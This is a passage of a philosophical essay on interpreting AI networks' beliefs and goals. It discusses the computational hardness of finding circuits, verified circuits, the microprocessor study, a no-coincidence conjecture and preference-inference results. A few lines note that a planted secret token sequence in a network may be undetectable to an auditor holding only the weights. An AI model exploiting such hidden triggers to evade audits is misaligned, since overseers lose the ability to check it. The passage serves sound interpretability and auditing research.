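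One kind of computational limit may bear on whether an interpretation is correct, even for someone who agrees with Lewis. Some philosophers have argued that any sufficiently complex object, such as a waterfall, carries out any computation, including a chess program, if one labels its states suitably. Aaronson replies that anyone who tried to choose chess moves this way would find that the labelling did all the computation. He argues that one should call two computations equivalent only if one can translate between them with less computing power than the original problem requires.

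The same requirement seems reasonable for a scheme that assigns beliefs to a network's states. Suppose a network has only read a 500-digit number, and a scheme ascribes to it a belief about the number's prime factors. If the scheme has to factor the number to ascribe this belief, the ascription is no evidence that the network has worked out the factors. Lewis could accept this requirement as a further constraining principle, since it limits what the correct scheme may do and doesn't depend on how clever or patient the interpreter is.

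## Finding the internal structure behind a belief

An auditor who can't test every prompt might look for the part of the network that produces an answer and work out how it operates. If she found that a small group of units supplies "Canberra" whenever an answer depends on Australia's capital, she could predict the network's answers to many prompts she never ran. She might also find mechanisms that random trials would miss, such as one that makes the network respond to a secret sequence of tokens.

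On Lewis's later account, beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour. This gives the interpreter another reason to examine a system's internal structure, because Block's lookup table suggests that no list of behaviours can establish that the system has such states.

Some researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that are sufficient or necessary for some behaviour. They hope that each of a large network's abilities comes from a small circuit that a person could understand.

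### What full access was supposed to provide

Many people in psychology, linguistics and neuroscience expect this search to be much easier in an artificial network than in a brain. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) calls this expectation folklore and collects examples of it. Lindsay and Bau wrote that experiments on artificial networks are easier because the networks are "fully observable and perturbable". Chris Olah and other researchers wrote that neuroscientists "might give a great deal to have the access to weights" that people who study artificial networks already have.

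Adolfi and colleagues assume complete access to the network and ask how much computation it takes to answer basic questions about it, starting with which neurons (units) are enough to produce a behaviour. Their networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons passes its activations only to the next layer. A circuit is any subset of the neurons, with the connections between them. They delete everything outside the circuit, which has the same effect as fixing the deleted neurons' activations at zero.

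A circuit C of a network M is locally sufficient for an input x if it gives the same output as the whole network on x, so that C(x) = M(x). It is globally sufficient if this holds for every possible input. The whole network is trivially sufficient in both senses, so the interesting question is whether a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons exists.

### A triangle in eleven neurons

To show that this question is hard, Adolfi and colleagues turn a well-known hard problem, CLIQUE, into a question about circuits. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by lines, called edges. CLIQUE asks whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. The problem is NP-complete. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, give the construction in full. Given a graph and a number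 k, they build a network with four layers, in which every connection has weight 1:

1. One input neuron receives the input, which is 1.
2. One neuron for each vertex receives the input neuron's activation and passes it on.
3. One neuron for each edge adds the activations of the edge's two end points and the constant −1. It is active only if both end points are present, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 but 1 − 1 = 0.
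4. One output neuron adds the activations of all the edge neurons and the constant −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1). It outputs 1 if the result is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, all know each other, except that C and D don't know each other. The graph has 4 vertices and 5 edges, so the network has 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 neurons. A search for a triangle uses k = 3, which makes the output neuron's constant −2. In the whole network, all five edge neurons are active, so the sum is 5 − 2 = 3 and the output is 1.

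A sufficient circuit must also output 1, so it needs at least three active edge neurons, because two would give 2 − 2 = 0. Each active edge neuron needs both its endpoints. Three edges among three vertices form a triangle, and any other three edges involve at least four vertices. A circuit with 8 neurons has room for the input, the output, three edges and three vertices, so a sufficient circuit of that size exists exactly when the graph has a triangle. Here, the neurons for A, B and C and for the edges between them form such a circuit with the input and output.

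If the four people instead form a square, each knowing only two neighbours, the graph has 4 edges and no triangle. Its network has 10 neurons. Any three edges of the square involve all four vertices, so the smallest sufficient circuit has 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 neurons, and a search for one with 8 fails.

In general, the graph has a clique of size k exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. Triangles are easy to find because 1,000 people form only about 166 million groups of three, but they form more than 10⁵⁷ groups of 30. A fast method for finding small sufficient circuits in every network would also find cliques of any size quickly, which would show that P equals NP.

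The construction also covers global sufficiency. The network has only one input neuron, and on input 0 the network and all its circuits output 0. So a circuit that matches the network on input 1 matches it on both possible inputs.

### Shallow networks and approximate answers

A small circuit might be feasible to find, but only with an algorithm much faster than trying every possibility. Suppose a network has a million neurons and the auditor is looking for a circuit of 20. Trying every group of 20 would take more than 10¹⁰¹ trials. An algorithm that took 2²⁰ · n² steps for n neurons would need only about 10¹⁸ steps, which is within reach of current hardware. Problems with algorithms like this are called fixed-parameter tractable, because the exponential part of the work depends only on a small parameter, here the size of the circuit.

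Adolfi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, that finding sufficient circuits is not fixed-parameter tractable in this sense, even when the circuit's size and the network's depth, number of inputs, number of outputs, largest weight and largest constant are all small. The network built from a graph has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, and its largest constant and the size of the circuit depend only on k. If finding sufficient circuits were fixed-parameter tractable in these quantities, CLIQUE would therefore be fixed-parameter tractable in k, which the assumption rules out.

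An auditor would probably accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one. But under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to find a circuit with at most d extra neurons, for any fixed d. Adolfi and colleagues prove this by joining d + 1 copies of the same network. If an algorithm included at most 10 extra neurons across 11 copies, at least one copy would have none, so the algorithm would have found a smallest circuit for the original network.

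They also rule out schemes that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size, given enough computing time. This doesn't by itself exclude an algorithm that always stays within, say, twice the smallest size. They also rule out fast algorithms that are wrong in only a few cases or right with high probability, and algorithms that are always right and usually fast.

The local circuit problem is NP-complete, so an auditor can translate it into a satisfiability problem and try existing software for solving it, which often works well in practice. The global circuit problem is harder, as far as anyone knows, because it asks whether some circuit matches the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains what other researchers have called interpretability illusions, in which a circuit reproduces a network's behaviour on a set of test inputs but fails on inputs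 of another kind.

### Questions with feasible answers

An interpreter might ask for other things besides sufficient circuits. The table lists some that Adolfi and colleagues analyse, and how hard each is when the behaviour concerns known inputs.

| What the auditor asks for | What it would tell her | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that suffice for the output | A short account of how the network can produce it | NP-complete |
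| At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | Where to intervene so that no backup can take over | NP-hard, perhaps harder |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | What the output depends on in the network as it stands | NP-complete |
| At most k neurons whose activations, copied from another run, bring about that run's output | What carries the difference between two prompts | NP-complete |
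| Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | How much redundancy supports the behaviour | Feasible if the set is small |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential to it | One way to produce the output, and one way to break it | Polynomial time |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Which neurons distinguish the two | Polynomial time |

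Answering the last question takes only one run per input. The auditor could collect prompts in which a user makes either a false claim or a true one, record every activation, and list the neurons that are above some threshold for all the false claims and below it for all the true ones. The list doesn't show that the network uses those neurons, but she can test whether it does by changing their activations, and the problem remains tractable. Testing for redundancy is also practical for small sets, since 20 suspected neurons have only about a million subsets.

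Adolfi and colleagues call the sufficient circuit with one essential neuron quasi-minimal. To find one, the auditor puts the neurons in some order and removes them from the front. Removing none leaves the output unchanged and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point in between, removing one more neuron must break the behaviour. She can find such a point by repeatedly testing halfway between a case that works and one that fails, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

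The order determines how useful the result is. In the network built from the four acquaintances, the order might start with D, the edge AD, the edge BD and then C. Removing the first five neurons breaks the output, removing the first two or three does not, and removing the first four does. The procedure thus finds the triangle of A, B and C and shows that this circuit fails without C. If A comes first instead, removing A alone leaves only two active edge neurons, so the procedure returns all 11 neurons, with A as the essential one. This answer is correct, since the whole network is a sufficient circuit and fails without A, but it is useless as a short description of the network.

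Adolfi and colleagues suggest that existing methods may often find quasi-minimal circuits. A widely used algorithm by Conmy and colleagues goes through a network's components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but it is well suited to finding these circuits. That would explain why the circuits it finds look informative but still contain parts that make no difference.

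### From circuits to beliefs

The network built from a graph also shows why these results don't transfer directly to belief. However large the graph, the network copies its input, which is either 0 or 1, to its output, and an interpreter can establish this with two runs. She may never find the network's smallest sufficient circuit, but it is hard to think of anything she would want to ascribe to the network that depends on that circuit.

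Neither local nor global sufficiency matches belief very well. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". A circuit that outputs "Canberra" for every input would be locally sufficient for that prompt, even though it encodes nothing about Australia. A globally sufficient circuit has to reproduce everything the model does, including poetry and arithmetic, so the smallest one is a compressed copy of the model rather than the structure behind one belief. The auditor needs the parts that make the model treat Canberra as the capital across the prompts where this matters, such as questions about embassies or where parliament sits. She can test many such prompts, but she first has to decide which ones bear on the belief.

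A belief also need not correspond to a small circuit. If all of a system's beliefs and desires form a single state, as Lewis preferred to think, no separate part of the network has to be the belief about Canberra. Even if one part is that belief, it might be large or have several backups. Small circuits are easier for people to read, but the common-sense role of belief includes no requirement about size.

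Like the hardness results about dispositions, these theorems concern the worst case, and researchers do not train networks to encode cliques. Adolfi and colleagues reply that worst-case analysis is appropriate while so little is known about the structure of trained networks, because it shows which problems researchers can solve without extra assumptions. They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but think the experimental evidence so far is against it, since current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that do not behave like the network. This evidence is fairly weak, because poor methods would give the same results even if the search were easy. Adolfi and colleagues also say that the theorems should not stop people from trying to interpret networks, and recommend looking for regularities that would make the search feasible.

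One such regularity is redundancy. If many circuits in a network can produce the same behaviour, a rough search is more likely to find one of them. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that these circuits may be competing explanations of the behaviour.

Language models alternate multilayer perceptrons with attention heads. Adolfi and colleagues claim only that their results for multilayer perceptrons carry over to language models to some extent, when researchers look for circuits neuron by neuron. Adding attention heads seems unlikely to make the general problem easier, but it does change which parts of the network are natural to treat as components. Researchers who treat whole heads or layers as single components have far fewer subsets to search, but they learn less about what happens inside each component.

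### Circuits with proofs

A circuit that matches the network on test inputs may not match it on inputs in between. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a few images and find circuits that provably agree with the network, within a set tolerance, on every image that differs from one of the originals by at most a small amount at each pixel. The proofs cover infinitely many images, which testing can't do, but they don't cover every possible input.

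One method for finding a circuit uses a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a region leads to a certain kind of output or finds one that does. The method joins a copy of the candidate circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. The search starts with the full network and goes through its components one at a time, removing a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the full network within that tolerance.

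Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same procedure based on testing the given images alone, using four small image networks:

| Task | Components searched | Tested circuits that held throughout the region | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
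| Objects and animals | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

A filter is a group of units that apply the same weights to different parts of an image. All the proved circuits held throughout the region, as their proofs guaranteed. Finding a circuit by testing took less than half a second. The proved circuits were slightly larger than the tested ones, averaging about 16 neurons versus 13 for handwritten digits. But 16 neurons are half of that network, so even a proved circuit may be a poor summary of it.

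The proofs also allow more exact claims about how small a circuit is. Hadad and colleagues illustrate these with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components are 1. Component v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ are both 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and v₆ is always 0. Most of this cancels out, so the network's output is simply x₂. Four circuits compute the same output:

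- {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is quasi-minimal, since it fails without v₁.
- {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal. It fails if any single component is removed, but still works if v₂ and v₃ go together.
- {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because no smaller part of it works.
- {v₁} is cardinally minimal, which means that no sufficient circuit has fewer components.

An auditor who removes components one at a time until removing any other would break the circuit can be sure only that the circuit is locally minimal. She might still be able to remove several components at once. Hadad and colleagues prove that her circuit is subset-minimal, meaning that no group of components can be removed either, if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. They also give conditions under which this holds.

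To search for the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for sets of components whose removal always breaks the behaviour. In the network of four acquaintances, removing A does this, so every sufficient circuit contains A. Removing C and D together also does it, so every sufficient circuit contains at least one of them. The smallest circuit is the smallest collection that includes at least one component from every such set. Finding it is NP-complete too, but existing software often succeeds. In experiments on the digit network, they considered only sets of up to three components. This gave a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, and some of the circuits they had found by removing components were that size.

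Verification is the bottleneck. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, though they expect the tools to keep improving. The digit network has 10,479 weights and constants, while large language models have billions of weights. It is also less clear what region an auditor should choose for text, because changing one word of a prompt can reverse its meaning, while a slightly altered image usually shows the same thing.

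### Recording every transistor

Having every measurement of a much smaller system doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and game consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, so they could record the state of every transistor at every moment and remove any of them. They treated the start of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Engineers designed the chip, so its organization is known, which includes registers that store numbers, circuits that add them, and a part that decodes instructions.

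Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn. Somewhat under half of the removals had no effect, and a similar number stopped all three games. A few hundred transistors were needed for some games but not others, because they carry out simple operations, such as addition, that only some of the games need. No transistor on the chip is devoted to a particular game, but a neuroscientist who treated the chip like a brain might conclude from these results that some were devoted to *Donkey Kong*.

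In another analysis, the activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn, though no part of the chip was designed to handle brightness. A method that looks for common patterns in all the recordings did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the analyses revealed how the chip stores numbers, adds them and follows instructions.

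An auditor could make the same mistake with a language model. If removing a unit stops the model from answering "Canberra", the unit may store the fact, or it may help to parse questions or produce capital letters. She can only tell these possibilities apart by testing the model on many other prompts, with some idea of what else the unit might do.

Jonas and Kording tested only particular methods, so their study doesn't show that the chip is impossible to understand from such data. An engineer who looked at the same wiring with adders and registers in mind could identify them. The methods lacked the right concepts, and more recordings would not have supplied them. An interpreter of a network at least has one set of concepts to try, since Lewis's principles describe what beliefs and desires would do. The interpreter would still have to find out whether the network's parts correspond to these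 concepts, and there is no design document to check the answer against.

### Whether there is an explanation to find

A failed search for an explanation may mean that the explanation is hard to find or that none exists. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain the behaviour of neural networks, proposed a conjecture in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025) that separates these possibilities. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

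The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are sequences of simple operations on strings of bits that never send two different inputs to the same output. (These are complete programs, unlike the circuits inside a network.) Each circuit's input and output are both 3n bits long. A circuit counts as special if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros.

A special circuit is very unlikely to arise by chance. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should. The chance that none would, as in a special circuit, is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

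Some special circuits have an obvious explanation. Suppose a circuit always flips the last bit and never changes it again. An input that ends in zeros then gives an output that ends in 1, whatever happens to the other bits. Anyone who knows to look at the last bit can check this in moments, without trying a single input. The conjecture is that every special circuit has an explanation that is easy to check, even if it is much less obvious. More exactly, there is a fast checking program V that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that

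- for every special circuit, some explanation of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of the circuit) makes V accept, and
- for 99 percent of random circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

The second condition allows V to accept some circuits that are not special, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones. V therefore has to recognize some structure that makes a circuit unusual, but this structure need not amount to a proof that no input of the forbidden kind exists. If V had to be right about every circuit, an accepted explanation would be a short proof of this kind, and most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

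The conjecture doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanation quickly. Someone who builds a special circuit may know why it works and be able to tell others, but someone given only the finished circuit could search for the reason indefinitely. The same is true of someone who plants a secret sequence in a network and an auditor given only the weights.

The Alignment Research Center offered the conjecture without a proof, and it does not directly cover neural networks, but the same reasoning applies to them informally. If a model treats Canberra as the capital of Australia in a million different contexts, we would expect something in its trained weights to explain this, because a network with random weights would be very unlikely to do it by chance. A checkable explanation might describe thousands of small interactions between units without mentioning beliefs. The auditor would still have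 to decide whether those interactions together form a state that plays the role of a belief.

If some networks behave this consistently for no reason that anyone can check, Lewis's 1974 principles would apply to them just as well as to other networks. Such a network might also have the inner state that his later account requires, but no auditor could confirm this by understanding how the network works.

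## Whether complete facts fix a single interpretation

With unlimited computing power, an auditor could run every prompt, find the smallest circuit behind each behaviour, and test every possible list of beliefs and desires. She might still find two lists that fit all the facts equally well, just as a Sudoku grid with too few printed numbers has several solutions no matter how fast the computer is. Unlimited computing power would overcome intractability, but it would not remove this indeterminacy.

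In the answer-or-search example, the model's choices at first fit two combinations of confidence and dislike of searching, but a bet distinguished between them. Interpretation is strictly indeterminate only when no further fact would decide between the competing interpretations.

### What Lewis allowed to be indeterminate

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy about the parts of sentences. Suppose someone pairs each city with another, such as Leeds with Lyon, and interprets "Leeds" as referring to Lyon and "is rainy" as applying to a city if and only if its partner is rainy. "Leeds is rainy" is then true if and only if Lyon's partner, Leeds, is rainy. The sentence has the same truth conditions, although both of its parts are interpreted differently. Lewis did not regard this as a threat, since it doesn't affect what Karl believes or when his sentences are true.

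Lewis also accepted that a person's beliefs and desires can be indeterminate when the person fits the common-sense theory imperfectly. If no interpretation satisfies every principle, several may be equally good compromises, with no fact about which is right. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson 2021) quotes his example of "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". It may be neither true nor false that such a thief wants the things he steals.

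As Elliott notes, Lewis conjectured that two interpretations that disagree about Karl's attitudes could not both satisfy all the principles perfectly, but he gave no proof. His credo was that if someone proved that the known constraints allow two perfect solutions, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

No counterexample could refute this credo, so it looks like an evasion, but there is a reason for it. If people ordinarily treat the difference between two interpretations as a real difference in what Karl believes, then the common-sense theory presumably contains something that distinguishes them, even if nobody has written it down. The credo is much less convincing where people have no common-sense views, and they have few about neural networks.

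Davidson was less troubled by rival interpretations. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The comparison suggests that two interpretations differ harmlessly if each merely restates the other, but not if Karl expects rain according to one and doesn't according to the other.

### An exam result with two interpretations

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the indeterminacy is often of the harmful kind. They assume there is a fact about what a person believes, and ask whether an interpreter could deduce it from physical facts using decision theory. Both Lewis and Davidson were impressed by a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility relative to some probabilities and utilities. If the interpreter could infer Karl's preferences from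 his behaviour, the theorem would seem to give her his beliefs and desires.

The theorem belongs to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people prefer one proposition to another roughly according to how welcome each would be as news. A proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Karl is waiting for an exam result. The table gives two interpretations of him.

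| Result | Credence (A) | Utility (A) | Credence (B) | Utility (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 0.30 | 2 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| Pass | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fail | 0.30 | −2 | 0.15 | −4 |

According to A, Karl thinks an ordinary pass is the most likely result. According to B, he thinks a distinction is more likely, and he dreads failure twice as much as he does according to A. Yet A and B give him all the same preferences between these results and combinations of them. For instance, the news that he has not failed is worth 0.86 according to A and 0.71 according to B, but on both it is better than news of a pass and worse than news of a distinction.

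This happens because the preferences fix only the product of probability and utility. The product is 0.6 for a distinction, 0 for a pass and −0.6 for a fail in both interpretations. If a proposition has probability p and utility v according to A, then B gives it

p′ = p(1 + v/4) and v′ = v/(1 + v/4).

Multiplying p′ by v′ cancels the factors. As long as v is above −4, v′ rises whenever v rises, so the order of preference stays the same. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that for a great many pairs of propositions, Karl's preferences leave open which one he believes more strongly, unless his utilities are unbounded, which they find psychologically doubtful.

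Davidson's version has the same problem, because he wanted to find out which sentences a speaker holds true before assigning meanings to them. Suppose one set of probabilities assigns 0.6 to one sentence and 0.4 to another, while a different set that fits the speaker's preferences equally well reverses these numbers. If she holds a sentence true when its probability is above 0.5, the interpreter can't tell which of the two she holds true. The principle of charity then leads to different meanings for her words, depending on which set the interpreter uses.

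### The trilemma

Decision theorists know several ways to obtain unique probabilities, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them helps the interpreter. On their account, a representation theorem either allows several interpretations, as Jeffrey's does, or relies on conditions that no ordinary person meets, or requires information that the physical facts don't supply.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem requires too much. It yields unique probabilities only for someone who has preferences between all acts, where an act is any assignment of consequences to states of the world. These include constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. If Karl thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, he must have preferences about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. No such act seems physically possible.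 Later work by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needs only two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two are too many. It would be odd if having beliefs required having preferences about impossible acts.

James Joyce keeps Jeffrey's theory and adds a separate ranking of propositions by how confident the person is in them. This ranking would immediately settle whether Karl thinks a distinction is more likely than a pass. But the ranking describes his beliefs, which the interpreter is supposed to be working out.

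Richard Bradley instead extends Jeffrey's theory to preferences about "if" sentences. Someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can offer Karl chicken with wine or beef with beer and see which he takes, but she can't offer him a choice that reveals which "if" sentence he prefers. Nor can she present the sentences to him, as Davidson might, since she would first have to know which of Karl's words means "if". Davidson had a method for identifying words such as "and" and "not", which make the truth of a sentence depend only on the truth of its parts, but "if" does not work that way in Bradley's theory.

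### Elliott's defence of Lewis

Elliott replies that Lewis never meant to derive beliefs from preferences alone. On Lewis's view, the interpreter needs some probabilities and utilities that make reasonable sense of Karl, and these can exist even if he violates the axioms of every representation theorem. Jeffrey's theorem, for example, requires preferences about infinitely many propositions, but his theory of how people choose does not. The demands of Savage's theorem are therefore no problem for Lewis. Contrary to the usual reading, Elliott thinks the theorems show that preferences in general don't determine beliefs, because the theorems give a unique answer only under unrealistic conditions.

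Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate that Lewis might use Charity to choose between the remaining interpretations. They object that the interpreter can't apply it without already knowing what Karl's evidence means to him and what he believed before he had any evidence. Elliott answers that the interpreter doesn't have to establish these things first, because Lewis defined experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions together. An inner state counts as the experience of seeing something round partly because round things normally cause it and partly because it normally leads to the belief that something round is there. The interpreter can solve for all of these states at once, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations.

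Elliott gives the example of an "option-fatalist", someone who is always certain that the only thing she can do is the thing she in fact does. Interpreting anyone this way satisfies Rationalization, since the only available option is always the best one. But nobody who started with reasonable beliefs and had an ordinary life would become so certain, so considering a person's evidence rules out this interpretation, even though considering their behaviour can't.

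The exam example shows how much the choice of interpretation depends on such considerations. Lewis's simplified principle of fit, which Elliott defends as an approximation, concerns what Karl would do after every possible piece of evidence. Even so, it doesn't separate A from B. The value of an option after some evidence is the utility of the proposition that combines the option with the evidence, and the formula that converts A into B covers every proposition. A and B therefore predict the same choices after all possible evidence. An auditor with two such interpretations of a network could not learn which was right by rerunning the network, no matter how many times.

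Lewis expected this. Elliott quotes his remark that principles of fit "can be expected to underdetermine the assignment of content very badly". Among interpretations that fit equally well, Lewis preferred the one that assigns more reasonable attitudes, and this preference is part of what he called the principles of humanity. If Karl has taken ten similar exams and earned a distinction in three of them, a credence of 0.3 is more reasonable than 0.45, so A is the better interpretation.

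The lottery ticket in the answer-or-search example depended on the same kind of help, because the auditor assumed that the model believed the stated chance of winning. Under an interpretation like B, the model overestimates its chances both with the ticket and with its own answer, and the predicted choices are the same. The model had no evidence for doubting the stated chance, which counts against that interpretation.

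Elliott's defence answers the trilemma as an objection to Lewis. But the trilemma still rules out inferring a network's beliefs and goals from its choices alone, however many one observes. Elliott also does not show that the full set of principles leaves only one interpretation, and he acknowledges that Lewis only sketched the principles of humanity. If Karl had never taken an exam before, A and B might both be reasonable. If they were, Lewis would have to say either that there is no fact about which result Karl thinks more likely or that some principle is missing. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider it foolhardy to count on finding such a principle.

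### Natural contents

In 1983 Lewis proposed that some contents are more eligible than others to be what someone believes or wants. The standard example is the invented colour "grue". A thing is grue if people examine it before 2100 and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. All the emeralds anyone has seen are both green and grue. Someone who expected unexamined emeralds to be grue would expect them to be blue, but until 2100 nothing she found would contradict her. Lewis said an interpreter should not ascribe such expectations to Karl without special reason, because green is a more natural property than grue. He said the same of peculiar desires, such as wanting a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case one wants to live for an even number of weeks.

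Lewis also used naturalness to argue against reinterpretations such as swapping Leeds and Lyon. Being rainy is a more natural property than being paired with something rainy on a list, so it is the better candidate for what "is rainy" means.

Naturalness does not determine which credence to assign in the exam example. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson observe that probability functions that fit the same preferences need not differ in how natural they are, and a credence of 0.45 is no less natural than one of 0.3. Elliott agrees that later writers have overemphasized naturalness, which was only one of several factors in Lewis's principles of humanity.

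The other factors are weaker for a neural network than for Karl. Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have basic desires unlike ours, and Lewis would presumably have allowed the same for machines. But each unfamiliar desire the interpreter accepts as possible leaves her with interpretations that she could have ruled out for a human. Naturalness might weaken less, because Lewis took it to be an objective feature of properties rather than a matter of human taste.

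### Rewards and planners

A mathematical result about inferring goals makes the need for such principles especially clear. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a machine that watches a person to learn what she wants. They assume the machine knows her entire policy, which is what she would do in every situation. They split the policy into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is her actual policy.

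The same question arises for a network. Suppose a bank's network has two actions, approving a payment and blocking it. It approves genuine payments and blocks fraudulent ones. At least three pairs fit this policy:

| Interpretation | Reward if payment is genuine | Reward if payment is fraudulent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | approve 1, block 0 | approve 0, block 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
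| Anti-rational, with reward −R | approve −1, block 0 | approve 0, block −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| No goal | 0 for everything | 0 for everything | Ignores rewards; approves genuine payments and blocks fraudulent ones |

According to the second line, the network wants to let fraud through and stop honest payments, but always chooses the action that least serves those aims. Further tests can't rule this out, because all three pairs produce the same action in every situation. Any reward function fits any policy when paired with a planner that ignores rewards.

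A machine that tried to serve someone's interests on this basis could go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with the person's policy would make its regret at least half as large as the worst possible. (Regret is the gap between the reward it could have obtained and the reward it does obtain.)

### Why simplicity does not choose

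Scientists often face several theories that fit all their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Suppose the shortest program for the bank network's policy is a million bits long. No pair that fits the policy can be much shorter, because adding one instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. The three pairs in the table are hardly any longer than the policy, since each consists of the policy with a few extra lines. The rational pair, for instance, gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and picks the action with the higher number. All three are therefore close to the minimum length, so simplicity gives no strong reason to reject any of them.

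It also doesn't help decide whether the network has a goal or its opposite. Adding a couple of minus signs to the program turns a pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), which produces the same policy.

The interpretation people would find most sensible is probably more complex than any of these. Suppose the network approves one fraudulent payment in a thousand. Under the sensible interpretation, the network aims to block fraud and sometimes makes mistakes, so the interpretation has to describe the flaws that produce exactly those mistakes. Under the rational pair, the network wanted to approve those payments. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner must give the size of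 every such bias.

This last step is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are informal. People disagree about what is rational, so a sensible interpretation seems to contain choices that the policy doesn't settle. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character program, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language that would exclude this. Still, Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the basic difficulty. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex wouldn't remove it either, because that would exclude the three pairs but not a mixture that used one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

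Lewis's principles exclude these interpretations. His principle of Rationalization rules out the anti-rational network, whose desires give it good reasons to do the opposite of what it does, and the network without goals, which has no desires to give it reasons. The rational pair satisfies that principle, but if the policy is at all complicated, the pair's reward amounts to a basic desire to do exactly what the network does in each situation. Lewis's limits on intelligible desires would count against such a desire.

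Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion. They note that people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Since observation and simplicity can't produce this agreement, people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The result shows that an interpreter can't replace Lewis's principles with more data and a preference for simple theories, so it isn't an objection to him. To interpret a network, she needs some reason to think that those assumptions apply to it.

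### Looking inside Alice

A policy doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its actions, so the agent's internal structure might settle what the policy leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix, using the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and chooses to call rather than fold. She has a full house, kings and tens, and will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently.

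Alice may call because she wants the money and thinks she will win, or because she is attracted to Bob, thinks she will lose, and wants to flatter him with a large win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and calling fits both. The paper then supposes that we can read the program in her head. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 0.5, so she seems to want money. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if that chance is below 0.5, so she seems to want Bob.

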